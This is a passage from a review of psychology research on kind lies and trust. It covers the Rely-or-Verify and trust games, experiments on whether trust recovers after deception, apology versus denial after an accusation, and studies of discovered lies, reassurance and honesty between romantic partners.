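Levine and Schweitzer argue that Rely-or-Verify avoids these problems because the listener moves second. She can't be trying to encourage the claimant to treat her well, since he has already told the truth or lied. But she could still rely on him out of generosity, because an honest claimant earns 25 cents more if she does, and a liar earns $1.50 more. Generosity wouldn't explain why participants relied less on the kind liar, though, unless they felt more generous towards someone who had repeatedly told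 hurtful truths.

The games also differ in the order of moves. In the trust game, the partner chooses after learning that someone trusted him, and he may share because of it. In Rely-or-Verify, the claimant chooses before he knows whether the listener will take his word. Someone who is good at repaying trust but careless with the truth could therefore deserve more trust in the trust game than in Rely-or-Verify.

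A listener may also expect the truth from a claimant who is neither kind nor principled, because telling the truth is the safer choice for him. Levine and Schweitzer point out that it is also the honest and benevolent one. If listeners relied on him as rarely as they did in the pilot, he would earn an average of about 58 cents by telling the truth and 47 cents by lying.

The ratings in Study 4 give the Rely-or-Verify game some support. People who thought their partner had been more deceptive were less likely to rely on him (a correlation of −0.25), while in the trust game this belief was almost unrelated to whether they passed money (0.07). But perceived benevolence correlated with trust in both games, at 0.41 in Rely-or-Verify and 0.49 in the trust game.

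Which game participants played may even have affected how benevolent their partner seemed. Participants in the trust game rated the liar as more benevolent than the truth-teller (4.72 against 4.16), but in Rely-or-Verify the ratings did not differ significantly (4.30 against 4.46). Levine and Schweitzer suggest that Rely-or-Verify may make honest people seem more benevolent, which is plausible because telling the truth in that game helps the listener.

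A more basic objection is that people may not be weighing the odds at all. According to *Trust Versus Rationality*, people may trust out of emotion rather than calculation, and may focus more on their own action than on its outcome. Someone might pass her dollar because keeping it would feel like an insult to her partner. If so, the thresholds of 80% and two-thirds describe when trusting would pay, but we can infer little from them about what she believes.

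### How researchers have used the games since

Schilke and colleagues reviewed 204 trust experiments published up to the end of 2020 in 11 journals, mostly in management. They counted 34 that adapted or repeated the trust game and two that adapted or repeated Rely-or-Verify, a newer game that Schweitzer helped to invent. They describe Rely-or-Verify as particularly well suited to capturing integrity-based trust, but say that, like most such games, it lacks context, involves low stakes and covers only short-term relationships. They recommend combining such experiments with surveys, field studies and vignettes (short descriptions of imagined situations).

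The 2018 study by Levine, Bitterly and colleagues used both games to measure trustworthiness instead of trust. It compared people by guilt-proneness, the tendency to expect to feel guilty about doing wrong. In Rely-or-Verify, 82% of the most guilt-prone quarter of claimants told the truth, compared with 57% of the least guilt-prone quarter. The trust game showed a similar difference, with 54% and 35% returning money, but that experiment had only 139 participants and the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

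The study also suggests why claimants are honest. After the game, they rated four statements, including one about feeling a responsibility to tell the truth and another about caring whether their partner earned money. Claimants who felt bound to be honest also tended to care how the listener did, and the four answers were so closely related that the researchers combined them into a single score. That score had a correlation of 0.51 with telling the truth, compared with 0.16 for guilt-proneness. A listener trying to predict what a claimant will do therefore has good reason to consider the claimant's kindness as well as his honesty.

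Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) used a repeated version to study leaders and subordinates who cheat together. The pair's short-term results depended on either the subordinate's reported performance or his actual performance. The researchers measured how much subordinates cheated, what people thought of their leaders' character and whether they trusted them afterwards. They note that someone may trust a fellow cheat in one context and not in another. If both members of a pair can profit from an inflated report, a leader might accept it without believing it, so relying is a poor measure of integrity-based trust in that setting.

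Neither relying nor passing directly reveals what a player expects, so it would help to measure expectations separately. Beck (2020) designed an experiment to do this, based on financial advisers who lie to clients about private information. It measures dishonesty, mistrust, and what each player believes about the other. A researcher could use a design like this to distinguish a client who thinks her adviser is lying from one who thinks he is probably honest but doesn't want to take the risk.

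### Asking people whether they trust someone

Trust can also be measured by asking people about it, as in Study 4, where participants rated three statements after making their choice. "I trust my partner" and "I am willing to make myself vulnerable to my partner" were used in both games. The third statement was about whether the partner would return half the money in the trust game, or had sent an accurate message in the Rely-or-Verify game.

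Participants' trust ratings closely matched what they did, with correlations of 0.84 in the trust game and 0.80 in Rely-or-Verify. At those correlations, people who passed or relied would have rated their trust about three points higher on a seven-point scale than people who didn't. Participants may have partly adjusted their ratings to fit what they had just done. In Study 3b, however, some participants gave their ratings before the trust game and others after it, and the order didn't affect the main results.

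The ratings also show that the word "trust" is ambiguous. After the trust game, participants rated their trust in the kind liar at 4.11 and in the truth-teller at 3.54. After Rely-or-Verify, the ratings were 3.57 and 4.46. The two groups had read the same records and answered mostly the same questions, but they differed on whom they trusted more, presumably because each had a different decision in mind. A survey that asks whether people trust someone who told them a kind lie could get either answer if it doesn't specify what they would be trusting him with.

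More specific questions help with this. Schilke and colleagues describe a widely used scale by Mayer and Davis (1999), which was written about a company's top management and which researchers often adapt to other subjects. One statement is that management is very concerned about the employee's welfare, and another is that most people can be counted on to do what they say they will do. Someone could agree with a statement like the first about a kind liar and disagree with one like the second. Neither game lets her express both judgments in a single choice. But she has no money at stake when she answers the questions, and people may not act on their answers when they could lose money.

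Schilke and colleagues also urge researchers not to define trust as an intention and then measure it as an action in the same article. Levine and Schweitzer define trust as an intention but measure it mainly by what people did in the games. The distinction matters little in Study 4, where ratings and choices agree, but more in Study 3a, where they don't.

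## Whether trust recovers after a lie is discovered

Levine and Schweitzer measured trust only once, soon after participants learned about the lie, so they could not tell whether it later recovered. The employee with the weak presentation, who will still see her colleague every working day, might be wary of him for a month and then forget the lie, or she might still be checking what he tells her years later.

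In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) followed people through seven rounds with the same partner. Other researchers had suggested that lost trust comes back slowly or not at all. Schweitzer and colleagues expected recovery to depend on whether the partner had lied as well as behaved badly. Levine and Schweitzer later criticized the study for looking only at selfish lies.

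### A partner who starts badly and then behaves well

The 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played a version of the trust game. In each round a participant started with $6. If she passed it to her partner, it grew to $18 and he decided how much to return. She could also take $3 and leave him $3, but people rarely did. If he returned $9, she gained $3 by passing, and if he returned nothing, she lost $6. She could therefore expect to gain by passing only if she thought the chance of getting $9 back was above two-thirds.

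The partner did not exist. The experimenters had decided that he would return nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in every later round. After each round, participants learned what he had chosen to return, even if they had kept their money, so everyone saw exactly the same conduct. Only his handwritten notes differed:

- Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants got a note saying that he would return $12. The other half got no note.
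- Before round 3, some participants in each half got a promise, in which he gave his word that he would return $9 every round. Some got an apology, in which he said that he had "really screwed up" and was very sorry for trying to take so much. Others got both, or nothing.

The experiment had eight groups of 30 to 39 people. The false notes made participants pass their money more often at first. Judging by the average earnings that Schweitzer and colleagues report, participants who received the notes passed their money about 66% of the time in the first two rounds, compared with about 45% for those who did not.

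### The recovery curve

To describe what happened once the partner started behaving well, Schweitzer and colleagues fitted a curve to the choices in rounds 3 to 6:

trust in round *r* = *A* − *B* × exp(−*d* × (*r* − 3))

*A* is the upper limit that trust approaches if the good conduct continues, *B* is how far trust is below that limit in round 3, and *d* is the speed of recovery. In round 3 the exponential equals 1, so trust is *A* − *B*. After that, the gap shrinks by the same proportion every round.

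The curve shows trust on a logit scale, the natural logarithm of the odds of passing. On this scale, 0 means a 50% chance of passing, 3 means about 95% and −3 about 5%. The full model also includes a term for each participant, since some people are more trusting than others. It has separate terms for the change between rounds 2 and 3 and for the last round.

For participants who never got a note, the estimates are *A* = 4.37, *B* = 7.40 and *d* = 0.745, so trust in round 3 is 4.37 − 7.40 = −3.03, or about a 5% chance of passing. One round later, the gap shrinks from 7.40 to 3.51 and trust rises to 0.86, or about a 70% chance. For participants who got the false notes and nothing afterwards, *A* is only 0.35, *B* is 3.16 and *d* is 2.81. The next table gives the resulting chance of passing for someone of average trustfulness.

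| Round | Bad conduct only | Bad conduct and lies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 6% |
| 4 | 70% | 54% |
| 5 | 94% | 58% |
| 6 | 97% | 59% |
| Ceiling | 99% | 59% |

The lies made no difference in round 3, when hardly anyone in either group was willing to pass. As the partner continued to behave well, trust recovered almost completely among people who had seen only bad conduct, but among those who had also heard lies it recovered quickly to a little over half and then stopped rising.

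Across all participants, some of whom were much more trusting than others, trust had a ceiling of about 89% without lies and 52% with them. Schweitzer and colleagues therefore conclude that trust damaged by deception "never fully recovers".

### How far the result goes

The gap in round 6 is well established. Schweitzer and colleagues estimate it at 36 percentage points, and it could plausibly be from about 22 to 50. The gap between the ceilings is much less certain, with a plausible range of roughly 4 to 70 points, because the ceilings are extrapolated from a curve fitted to four rounds, and the formula assumes that trust levels off. The experiment could not have detected a recovery that takes people who have been lied to 20 good rounds instead of four.

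The participants who got the false notes had also lost money more often, because the notes had persuaded them to pass. Those losses may explain some of their later caution. Schweitzer and colleagues did find that people who passed early tended to recover their trust faster, but those people may simply have been more trusting to begin with.

Some of what recovered may not have been trust, either. Just before round 7, the experimenters announced that it would be the last. For someone of average trustfulness, the fitted chance of passing then dropped from 97% to about 58% without lies, and from 59% to about 17% with them. Participants seem to have reasoned that a partner gains from treating them well only when he expects more rounds. Mayer and colleagues would call much of this confidence predictability, because it rested on the partner's incentives and had little to do with his character.

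The experiment made recovery easier than usual in one respect, because participants saw the partner's good conduct even when they refused to deal with him. Outside the laboratory, someone who stops dealing with a liar may never find out that he has reformed. Schweitzer and colleagues mention an untrustworthy boss as an exception, because his staff still see how he behaves. Coworkers who share an office also keep seeing each other's behavior.

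By the end of the last round, the partner had returned a fair share five times in a row. Participants then rated his trustworthiness, integrity, honesty and reliability. Among those who received no later note from him, the four ratings averaged 2.21 out of 7 when he had lied and 3.48 when he had not.

Without a later note, the lies would also have eventually cost a real partner money. He would have earned $12.92 a round instead of $8.30 while he was cheating, for a total gain of $9.24. Over the next four rounds, he would have lost $7.56 of that because fewer people passed. At the estimated ceilings, he would have kept losing $3.33 a round, so one more ordinary round would have eliminated the remaining gain.

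### What promises and apologies added

The percentages below are worked out from the average earnings in each group.

| Note before round 3 | Passed in rounds 3–6, no lies | Passed in rounds 3–6, after lies | Ceiling, no lies | Ceiling, after lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 36% | 89% | 52% |
| Promise | 85% | 47% | 90% | 60% |
| Apology | 62% | 39% | 92% | 58% |
| Both | 79% | 50% | 86% | 73% |

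If the partner had not lied before, a promise made recovery much faster, raising the chance of passing in round 3 by 58 percentage points. By round 6 the advantage had fallen to 7 points, which was not statistically significant, and the estimated ceiling on recovery was the same with or without a promise. By then participants could presumably judge the partner by his conduct instead of relying on the promise.

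If he had lied, the same promise raised passing in round 3 by only about 7 points. This is consistent with participants giving little weight to a promise from someone whose last two assurances were false. They gave it some weight, since passing stayed around 10 points higher in the next few rounds, but they mostly waited to see what he did.

The apology had no significant effect, whether or not the partner had lied earlier. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The apology included no explanation and no offer to make up the loss. It was also worded to fit both partners who had lied and partners who had not, so it covered taking too much but didn't mention the lies. The researchers collected data from the two apology-only groups later than from the other groups, which makes comparisons between them less reliable.

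The bottom row of the table is harder to interpret. After both an apology and a promise, the ceilings with and without lies are only about 12 points apart, and the estimates are too imprecise to establish that a gap would be permanent. But in the rounds people actually played, those who had been lied to still passed much less often.

After round 2, the partner made no claims except the promise. Participants who got no promise therefore saw plenty of evidence that he had become fair but none that he had become truthful, which may be why their trust stopped rising. Their trust might have recovered further if he had kept making claims they could check.

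The colleague who praised a weak presentation would find it harder to show that he had changed than the partner in Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment, who could do so in any round by returning $9. If the colleague promises the employee that he will say what he really thinks from now on, his later praise can't confirm that he is keeping the promise. He has to wait until she does something badly and then tell her so.

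### Why one lie outweighs one truth

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains why trust is hard to regain after dishonesty by comparing dishonesty with incompetence. People assume that a skilled person sometimes performs badly, because she is tired or isn't trying, but that an unskilled person can't perform well. They therefore treat one success as strong evidence of skill and give little weight to one failure. They also assume that a dishonest person often tells the truth, when it suits him or when someone is watching, but that an honest person doesn't lie. This makes a single lie strong evidence of dishonesty, while telling the truth once is little evidence of honesty. In the paper's examples, a player who hits one home run is seen as a home-run hitter, and someone who embezzles once is still seen as an embezzler after years of good conduct.

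Bayes' rule shows how large this asymmetry can be. Suppose that honest people lie in 2% of the situations where lying would benefit them, and dishonest people in 40%. One lie then multiplies the odds that the speaker is dishonest by 20. One truth in such a situation divides them by only about 1.6 (0.98 ÷ 0.60), so it takes about six truths to cancel the lie. If the figures were 0.5% and 10%, one lie would still multiply the odds by 20, but cancelling it would take about 30 truths, because dishonest people would tell the truth almost as often as honest people.

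This reasoning applies less strongly to a kind lie if the listener believes that honest people tell such lies too. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of honest people and 60% of dishonest ones would falsely praise a weak presentation. A false compliment multiplies the odds of dishonesty by only 1.5, and one frank criticism of a weak presentation cancels that increase. A listener who thinks that honest people never flatter anyone would draw a much harsher conclusion from the same compliment. How long listeners hold a kind lie against someone may therefore depend on how common they think such lies are among honest people.

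### Whether to apologize or deny it

If admitting dishonesty is so damaging, a person accused of it may do better to deny it. Kim and colleagues tested this with 200 business students, who played a manager hiring a tax accountant. They watched a video of a job interview in which the recruiter mentioned that the candidate had been accused in her last job of filing a tax return that understated a client's income, either because she didn't know the rules or on purpose. The candidate then either took responsibility, apologized and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

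A separate group of 71 students rated her just before and just after hearing the accusation, which shows how far trust fell and how much of it recovered. The ratings below are for her integrity, out of 7.

| Accusation | Before it | After it | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She didn't know the rules | 5.32 | 3.51 | 5.32 | 4.27 |
| She did it on purpose | 5.11 | 2.14 | 2.73 | 4.39 |

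An apology for ignorance completely restored the job candidate's reputation for integrity, but not her reputation for competence. An apology for deliberate misreporting did very little to repair her reputation. When she was accused of dishonesty, students were more willing to hire her if she denied it than if she apologized (4.45 against 3.57), but when she was accused of ignorance, they were slightly more willing if she apologized (4.56 against 4.22). Neither response restored their willingness to hire her to its level before the accusation.

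These students never learned whether the accusation was true. In a second study, 444 students watched the interview and then read the state accounting board's ruling on the accusation. When the board found the candidate guilty, students who had heard her deny the accusation learned that she had told a selfish lie.

| Candidate found guilty | Integrity after an apology | Integrity after a denial | Willingness to hire after an apology | Willingness to hire after a denial |
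|---|---|---|---|---|
| She didn't know the rules | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| She did it on purpose | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |

A candidate who lied about an honest mistake was rated the same on integrity as one who had deliberately misreported a client's income. If a candidate was already guilty of dishonesty, lying about it did not lower her integrity rating further. Kim and colleagues worry that people hardly penalize this second lie, which gives guilty people a reason to risk a denial. That seems a little overstated, because the false denial still reduced willingness to hire her by more than a point.

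The board's ruling complicates the findings because it used the word "malfeasance" whatever the original accusation. Some students may therefore have concluded that the candidate accused of ignorance had acted deliberately, which would make her denial look worse than a lie about a mistake.

The study also included candidates who apologized for something they had not done. When the board cleared a candidate accused of deliberate misreporting, students rated her integrity at 5.30 if she had denied it and 3.39 if she had confessed. She had nothing obvious to gain from a false confession. Kim and colleagues attribute the low rating to suspicion caused by the inconsistency between her confession and the board's finding, though some students may have believed her rather than the board.

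Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, compared apology and denial by a company accused of corruption. Denial worked better even when the evidence against the company was strong. In Kim and colleagues' study, however, a guilty job candidate was better off having apologized. The results may differ because Kim and colleagues used an official verdict, which leaves less room for doubt than strong evidence does. People may also judge a company differently from a job candidate.

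Someone whose kind lie has been discovered can't sensibly deny it, but he can choose what to apologize for. If he says "I lied to you", he admits a failure of integrity, whereas if he says "I thought you needed encouragement, and I was wrong about that", he presents the lie as a mistake about what would help the listener, which is closer to a failure of competence. The second apology looks more promising, because Kim and colleagues found that the same incorrect tax return had very different consequences depending on whether people saw it as a failure of integrity or of competence. They did not test this kind of apology on lies, however, and in the experiments by Lupoli and colleagues, a note explaining the Sender's good intentions helped him only a little.

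### Whether people think character can change

Whether people trust someone again after an apology may depend partly on whether they think moral character can change. In *How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery* (Haselhuhn, Schweitzer and Wood, 2010), a partner broke participants' trust, then apologized and started behaving well. Participants who thought that character can change over time were more likely to trust the partner again than those who thought it is fixed.

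These beliefs are fairly easy to influence. The Association for Psychological Science's *I'm sorry, I've changed, I promise* describes an attempt to make people more or less forgiving by changing their beliefs. It reports that a simple message about moral character could lead people to adopt either belief. This makes it more likely that the belief affects trust, and isn't just something that forgiving people happen to hold.

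This fits Kim and colleagues' explanation. If character is fixed, an old lie is as informative as a recent one, and later good conduct can reduce its weight but not remove it. But recent conduct counts for more if character can change, so an old lie gradually stops mattering.

But the belief that people can change only helps someone who seems to want to change. Many people who tell kind lies think they did the right thing and would do it again. The employee may be sure that her colleague could stop flattering people but doesn't intend to. She would then find an apology from him unconvincing, whether or not she believes that people in general can change.

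Other characteristics of the person who was wronged may also matter. Haselhuhn et al. (2015) point out that most research on repairing trust has focused on what the offender can do, and they report that women tend to keep more trust than men do after a violation. Schweitzer and colleagues found no significant differences between men and women in their 2006 experiment.

### What a test of kind lies would need

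Neither the 2006 experiment nor Levine and Schweitzer's studies show what happens to trust in the months after someone discovers a kind lie, and there are good reasons not to guess by combining their results.

In the 2006 study, none of the eight groups met a partner whose false statement left them better off. Each lie came with a broken promise and an attempt to take everything. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that the lies did lasting harm to trust because they showed that the bad conduct was deliberate. A prosocial lie comes with no such conduct, so by their explanation it might do no lasting harm.

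Levine and Schweitzer's participants learned the motive along with the lie, whereas the employee may learn it months later or never. The goodwill from a kind lie may also fade. Campagna, Mislin and colleagues note in *The (mostly) robust influence of initial trustworthiness beliefs on subsequent behaviors* that theories of trust disagree about whether first impressions of someone's trustworthiness soon wear off or last through later dealings. If they wear off, the kind liar could lose his advantage in the trust game after a few rounds, but if they last, he could also remain at a disadvantage in the Rely-or-Verify game.

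A better experiment would combine parts of both designs:

1. Participants meet a partner who has told them a kind lie, a kind truth, a selfish lie or a hurtful truth. A fifth group knows nothing about the partner.
2. Some participants learn the payoffs when they discover the lie. Others learn only that the statement was false, or learn the motive several rounds later.
3. The partner then behaves fairly and truthfully for 20 rounds or more. In each round the participant decides whether to pass him money and whether to rely on a factual claim or pay to check it.
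4. In each round he also comments on a piece of her work, and she bets on whether it met a standard. Sometimes the work is poor and he says so.

The researchers could then fit a separate recovery curve to each decision. If kind lies build lasting trust, the amount of money passed should level off higher after a kind lie than after a hurtful truth. If every lie reduces the speaker's credibility, belief in his factual claims should level off lower after a kind lie than it does for the unknown partner. If listeners discount only remarks the speaker would have made whether or not they were true, their belief in his factual claims should never fall. They should give his praise little weight at first, then trust it again once he has criticized some of their work.

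The experiment would need about 290 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 70% of people passing in the final round. The groups in 2006 averaged 33 people, which was enough to find the large effect of selfish lies, but groups that small could easily miss a smaller effect of kind lies. It would also help to let some participants stop dealing with their partner, because people who leave after discovering a lie never see the good conduct that might have changed their minds.

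## Discovered lies between partners and close friends

The players in the trust experiments were strangers, and nearly everything they knew about each other came from the experimenters. A woman who finds out that her husband lied about her dress already has years of evidence that he cares about her, so a kind lie can't add much to it. She also expects him to be more open with her than a stranger would be, so the lie could do more damage to her belief in what he says. But she can weigh it against thousands of things he has told her that turned out to be true.

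Researchers have difficulty finding out which of these matters most, because they can hardly assign people to deceive their partners and then reveal the lies. They rely mostly on diaries, in which people record their own lies, and on people's memories of lies they discovered. Neither method can show that a lie caused what followed. The few experiments with couples and friends test narrower questions, such as the effect of praise.

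In the diary studies of the 1990s, people told fewer lies per social interaction to those they felt closer to, and felt more uncomfortable when they did lie to them. DePaulo and Kashy had predicted both results, because people value openness in close relationships and lying violates it. They also argued that altruistic lies can communicate caring, which might explain why a larger share of the lies people told their friends were altruistic.

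A lie from a close friend should therefore surprise the listener more than one from an acquaintance, but it is also more likely to be kind. The diaries can't show how the listener reacts to discovering the lie, because the liars kept them. They also don't show that closeness makes people honest, since people may instead grow close to those they have little need to lie to.

### What predicted distress and break-up

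McCornack and Levine (1990), in *When Lies Are Uncovered*, surveyed 190 people who had recently discovered that someone they had a relationship with had lied to them. The researchers asked them separately how important the information lied about was and how important the act of lying was. A wife who learns that her husband lied about a debt, for example, may care about the debt, the lying, or both.

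Participants tended to report stronger emotions after discovering a lie when they considered the information lied about important, when they considered the act of lying itself important, and when they were more involved in the relationship. The importance of the information was the best predictor of break-ups, both in participants' ratings and in their written accounts.

Most discovered lies did not end the relationship. According to a Macmillan textbook on interpersonal communication, 16% of the people in this research said they had broken up because of the lie. If that percentage covers the whole sample, the findings about break-ups come from only about 30 people.

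These results are fairly encouraging for people who tell small kind lies. A false compliment about a dress conceals little that matters, so it is unlikely to end a marriage. But people also tell well-meant lies about important things, as when a husband hides a serious illness to spare his wife worry. McCornack and Levine's findings suggest that his good intentions may not protect him much if she finds out, although they didn't compare kind lies with selfish ones.

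Suspicion also made people's emotions stronger when they thought the information or the act of lying was significant, even though one might expect prior doubts to make a lie less surprising. Perhaps discovering the lie confirmed a fear they had hoped was groundless. A listener who calmly discounts a friend's polite compliments is in a different position, because she never relied on them.

The survey relied on memory and included only lies that people had discovered and still remembered, which are probably worse than average. Participants also knew how things had turned out when they rated the importance of the information. Someone who has left her partner over a lie has a reason to describe the information as important, so the break-up may have influenced the rating as well as the other way round.

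How people discover a lie may also matter. The textbook reports that most people find out indirectly, by hearing about it from someone else or finding evidence such as a text message. If the wife hears from a friend that her husband disliked her dress, she also learns that he was honest with the friend but not with her.

### What a discovered lie leaves people wondering

Communication researchers have studied discovered lies as one of several types of events that make people less certain about a relationship. The list in Macmillan's *Uncertainty Events*, based on research by Planalp and Honeycutt (1985), includes deception, betrayed confidences, competing relationships, changes in closeness, and sudden or unexplained changes in someone's sexual behaviour, personality or values. Planalp and colleagues (1988) later repeated and extended the 1985 research.

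All these events can leave a person wondering why they happened and what they mean for the relationship. After discovering a lie, the wife may wonder what else her husband has lied about and whether his earlier compliments were sincere. Someone deceived by a stranger in a deception game has no earlier compliments to reconsider. A shared past can therefore make a lie more damaging, even though it also gives the wife more evidence of her husband's goodwill.

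A kind lie with an obvious motive, such as false praise for a dress when the wearer had no chance to change, may create very little uncertainty. This line of research can't show how common such cases are, because it studies only events that made people uncertain.

### Why liars and listeners disagree about good intentions

Kaplar and Gordon (2004), in *The Enigma of Altruistic Lying*, examined lies in romantic relationships from the points of view of the liar and the listener. People tended to excuse the lies they told but condemn the lies told to them. The same people took both roles, so the difference can't be due to liars being more forgiving people than listeners.

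Liars may be better informed about their motives because they know what they were thinking, but they also have an obvious reason to believe that they meant well. Guthrie and Kunkel (2013), in *Tell Me Sweet (and Not-So-Sweet) Little Lies*, used DePaulo's diary method to study romantic relationships, and drew on Kaplar and Gordon's reasons for doubting people who say they lied altruistically.

The case for giving kind liars credit for their intentions is weaker when partners can disagree about what those intentions were. Without a table of payoffs to show whom a lie benefits, a husband may sincerely think he lied for his wife's sake while she sincerely thinks he wanted to avoid an argument, and her trust in him depends on what she thinks. Senders and Receivers disagreed in much the same way about paternalistic lies.

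DePaulo and Kashy's diary figures depend on how participants classified their own lies. Their partners and friends might have counted fewer of those lies as being for someone else's benefit.

Memory could explain some of the gap, since the lies people remember telling may really have been kinder than the ones they remember discovering. But a survey of attitudes found a similar difference. In *Do As I Say, Not As I Do*, Curtis, Hart and colleagues (2014) asked men and women about white lies and other benevolent deception in their romantic relationships. People were more tolerant of telling such lies than of hearing them. Different memories can't easily explain this result, because the questions about telling and hearing lies were both about benevolent ones, though people may still have imagined their own lies as more benevolent.

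Motives can also be mixed. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research reveals three distinct types of liars in romantic relationships*, reports on studies that sort people who mislead their partners into three groups, with reasons that include trying to preserve the relationship. A lie told to preserve the relationship may be good for both partners, but a deceived partner who would have left if she had known the truth has little reason to be grateful for it.

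In *Lying Happily Ever After*, Kaplar developed a scale that measures attitudes to telling a partner altruistic white lies. People who preferred to tell the harsh truth were more satisfied with their relationships, and the link was strongest among younger people. They also had more positive illusions about their partners, seeing them in an especially favourable light.

Illusions about a partner may explain the link between favouring honesty and being happy as a couple, even if honesty itself has no effect. Someone who thinks his wife looks wonderful in everything rarely has a harsh truth to tell her, so he can easily favour honesty, while someone who has become critical of his partner has more to conceal. The data are correlational and fit this explanation as well as they fit the idea that kind lies make couples unhappy.

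### Suspecting a partner of careful kindness

A person can stop believing her partner's praise without ever catching him in a lie. Lemay and Clark (2008), in *Walking on Eggshells*, describe how this can happen to people who doubt that their partner accepts them:

1. She shows him that she is easily hurt.
2. She then believes that he sees her as fragile and insecure.
3. This makes her doubt that he means the kind things he says.
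4. Because she doubts them, she feels rejected. She thinks less of him and shows him again that she is hurt, which starts the process over.

In the formula for discounting praise, she has raised her estimate of how often he would praise her falsely, regardless of how often he actually does.

In Lemay and Clark's Study 1, people's general idea of dealing with someone vulnerable included others expressing regard they didn't feel. In Studies 2A, 2B and 4, people who said they had expressed vulnerability to a partner doubted the partner's sincerity more, because they believed the partner saw them as vulnerable. Those doubts predicted feeling rejected in Studies 3 and 4. In Study 4, feeling rejected predicted both a lower opinion of the partner and further expressions of vulnerability.

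Most of this evidence shows only that the steps tend to occur together as expected. In Study 5, however, Lemay and Clark experimentally changed how vulnerable participants thought they appeared to someone they had just met. Those who thought they appeared more vulnerable had more doubts about whether that person's expressed emotions were genuine. This is good evidence that the belief can cause the suspicion, but the participants had no long relationship with that person that might have reassured them or given them further reason for doubt.

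*You're Just Saying That* (Lemay and Clark, 2008), a companion paper, studied people whose self-worth depended on their looks or their intelligence. These people said they had shown their romantic partners how sensitive they were about that trait. Those who believed this more strongly were more likely to doubt their partners' praise, whether or not the partners had been insincere. An honest partner can therefore lose credibility because the other person thinks a kind partner would lie.

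These findings are a problem for the view that listeners merely discount what a kind liar says. On that view, the employee can ignore her colleague's compliments and think no worse of him. But a partner's compliments are often about how much he values the listener. If she decides he is just being careful with her, she loses one of her main reasons for thinking he loves her, and her doubts about his word can turn into doubts about his goodwill. Something like this seems to have happened to Lemay and Clark's participants, whose doubts about sincerity led to feelings of rejection.

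*On Deception and Social Connection* describes the liar's own distrust. This distrust may add to such suspicions, since a wife who often tells kind lies might expect to hear them too.

### Whether reassurance works anyway

An insecure person's suspicions are partly justified. *Interpersonal regulation of relationship partners' security* reports three experiments in which participants came to the laboratory with a friend or romantic partner. In the first, participants who had reason to think their partner was insecure became more concerned with making the partner feel secure. In the second, the researchers gave some participants this goal directly, and those participants expressed more positive opinions of their partners than the others did.

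The difference was greatest when their private opinions were negative, especially if the subject was important to the partner. So people who want to reassure someone seem to exaggerate most when the truth would hurt.

But in the third experiment, the researchers had some participants express positive regard, which made their partners feel more secure and more satisfied with the relationship. The effect was strongest for partners who had long doubted how much the other person valued them, even though, by Lemay and Clark's account, they should have been the least able to believe the reassurance.

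*More Than Words* (Marigold et al., 2007) cites considerable research that found the opposite, that people with low self-esteem benefit less than others from a partner's praise. The results may differ because a person who feels unappreciated has more room to improve when she does accept praise. How often she hears it may also matter. One warm conversation in a laboratory gives her little reason to think that her partner is humouring her, but the tenth compliment after an argument may well give her one. The experiment is the better evidence about cause, but it measured the immediate effect of praise on someone who didn't know why she was getting it, so it can't show how she would feel if she found out that her partner had exaggerated.

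Marigold and colleagues found that insecure people could benefit more from compliments when they learned to think about them differently. It may also help if the partner is sometimes critical. Lemay and O'Leary (2012) describe negativity as an "honesty credential" that can relieve the suspicions of people with low self-esteem. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a single frank criticism proved that a colleague was not someone who praises everything.

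### Honesty in 214 couples

Le, Chee and colleagues (2025), in *Expressed and Perceived Honesty Benefits Relationships Even When Couples Are Not Accurate*, studied couples who had been together for 15 years on average. Each person privately described something they wanted their partner to change. The researchers chose a topic that the person was willing to discuss but would be uncomfortable raising. In the laboratory, the person reread the description and told their partner about it, sharing as much or as little as they liked. The couple talked for six minutes and later switched roles.

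The speaker and the partner each rated how honest the speaker had been. Observers also compared a video of the conversation with the private description, which provided a measure of honesty that didn't depend on the couple's opinions. The table shows how much higher each person's relationship satisfaction was, on a seven-point scale, for every extra point of rated honesty.

| Who rated the speaker's honesty | Speaker's satisfaction | Partner's satisfaction |
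|---|---|---|
| The speaker | +0.91 | +0.30 |
| The partner | +0.21 | +0.77 |
| Observers | +0.13 (not significant) | +0.03 (not significant) |

Le and colleagues found that partners who thought the speaker was being honest felt better about the relationship and more motivated to change, whether or not the speaker agreed. The researchers had expected couples to benefit most when the partner accurately recognized the speaker's honesty, but they found no such benefit.

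The largest numbers in the table come from people who rated both the honesty and the relationship. Someone who is happy with her husband may rate him highly on everything, including honesty. To address this, Le and colleagues controlled for how satisfied people were beforehand, and most of the results remained. But they measured honesty rather than assigning it, so some other difference between more and less honest couples could still explain the results.

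The observers' ratings are the most useful for judging what a kind lie might do. On the day, they didn't predict how satisfied either person said they were, though observers thought the partners of more honest speakers seemed happier. Three months later, each extra point of observed honesty went with a rise of about six points in the partner's satisfaction, on a scale where the average was 129. This is a modest but worthwhile difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. A partner who hears less than the truth may therefore feel no worse at first but be less satisfied later. However, the observers' ratings predicted no other outcome at three months, so this result needs repeating.

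Speakers in the study rated their own honesty at 6.58 out of 7, and observers rated it at 6.23, so few speakers can have lied outright. The study mostly compares people who were completely honest with people who softened the message or left something out, so it is not a test of discovered lies. The University of Rochester summarized the finding as "Just tell the truth", which is stronger advice than the evidence supports.

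The study also found that partners' ratings of the speaker's honesty were only weakly related to the observers' ratings. Le and Chopik cite other research in *Harnessing the Benefits of Honesty for Individuals, Relationships, and Society* in which friends agreed very little about who was honest. So even after many years, partners may not know very accurately how often they flatter each other.

### When a kind lie may still help

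Le and Chopik think that people are generally too afraid of honesty. They cite laboratory and field studies by Levine and Cohen (2018), who instructed some people to be honest and found that honesty was more pleasant and brought people closer than participants had expected. Because the researchers told participants how to behave, these studies provide better evidence of honesty's effects than a survey can. They show that people overestimate the downsides of honesty, but they do not show that it never hurts.

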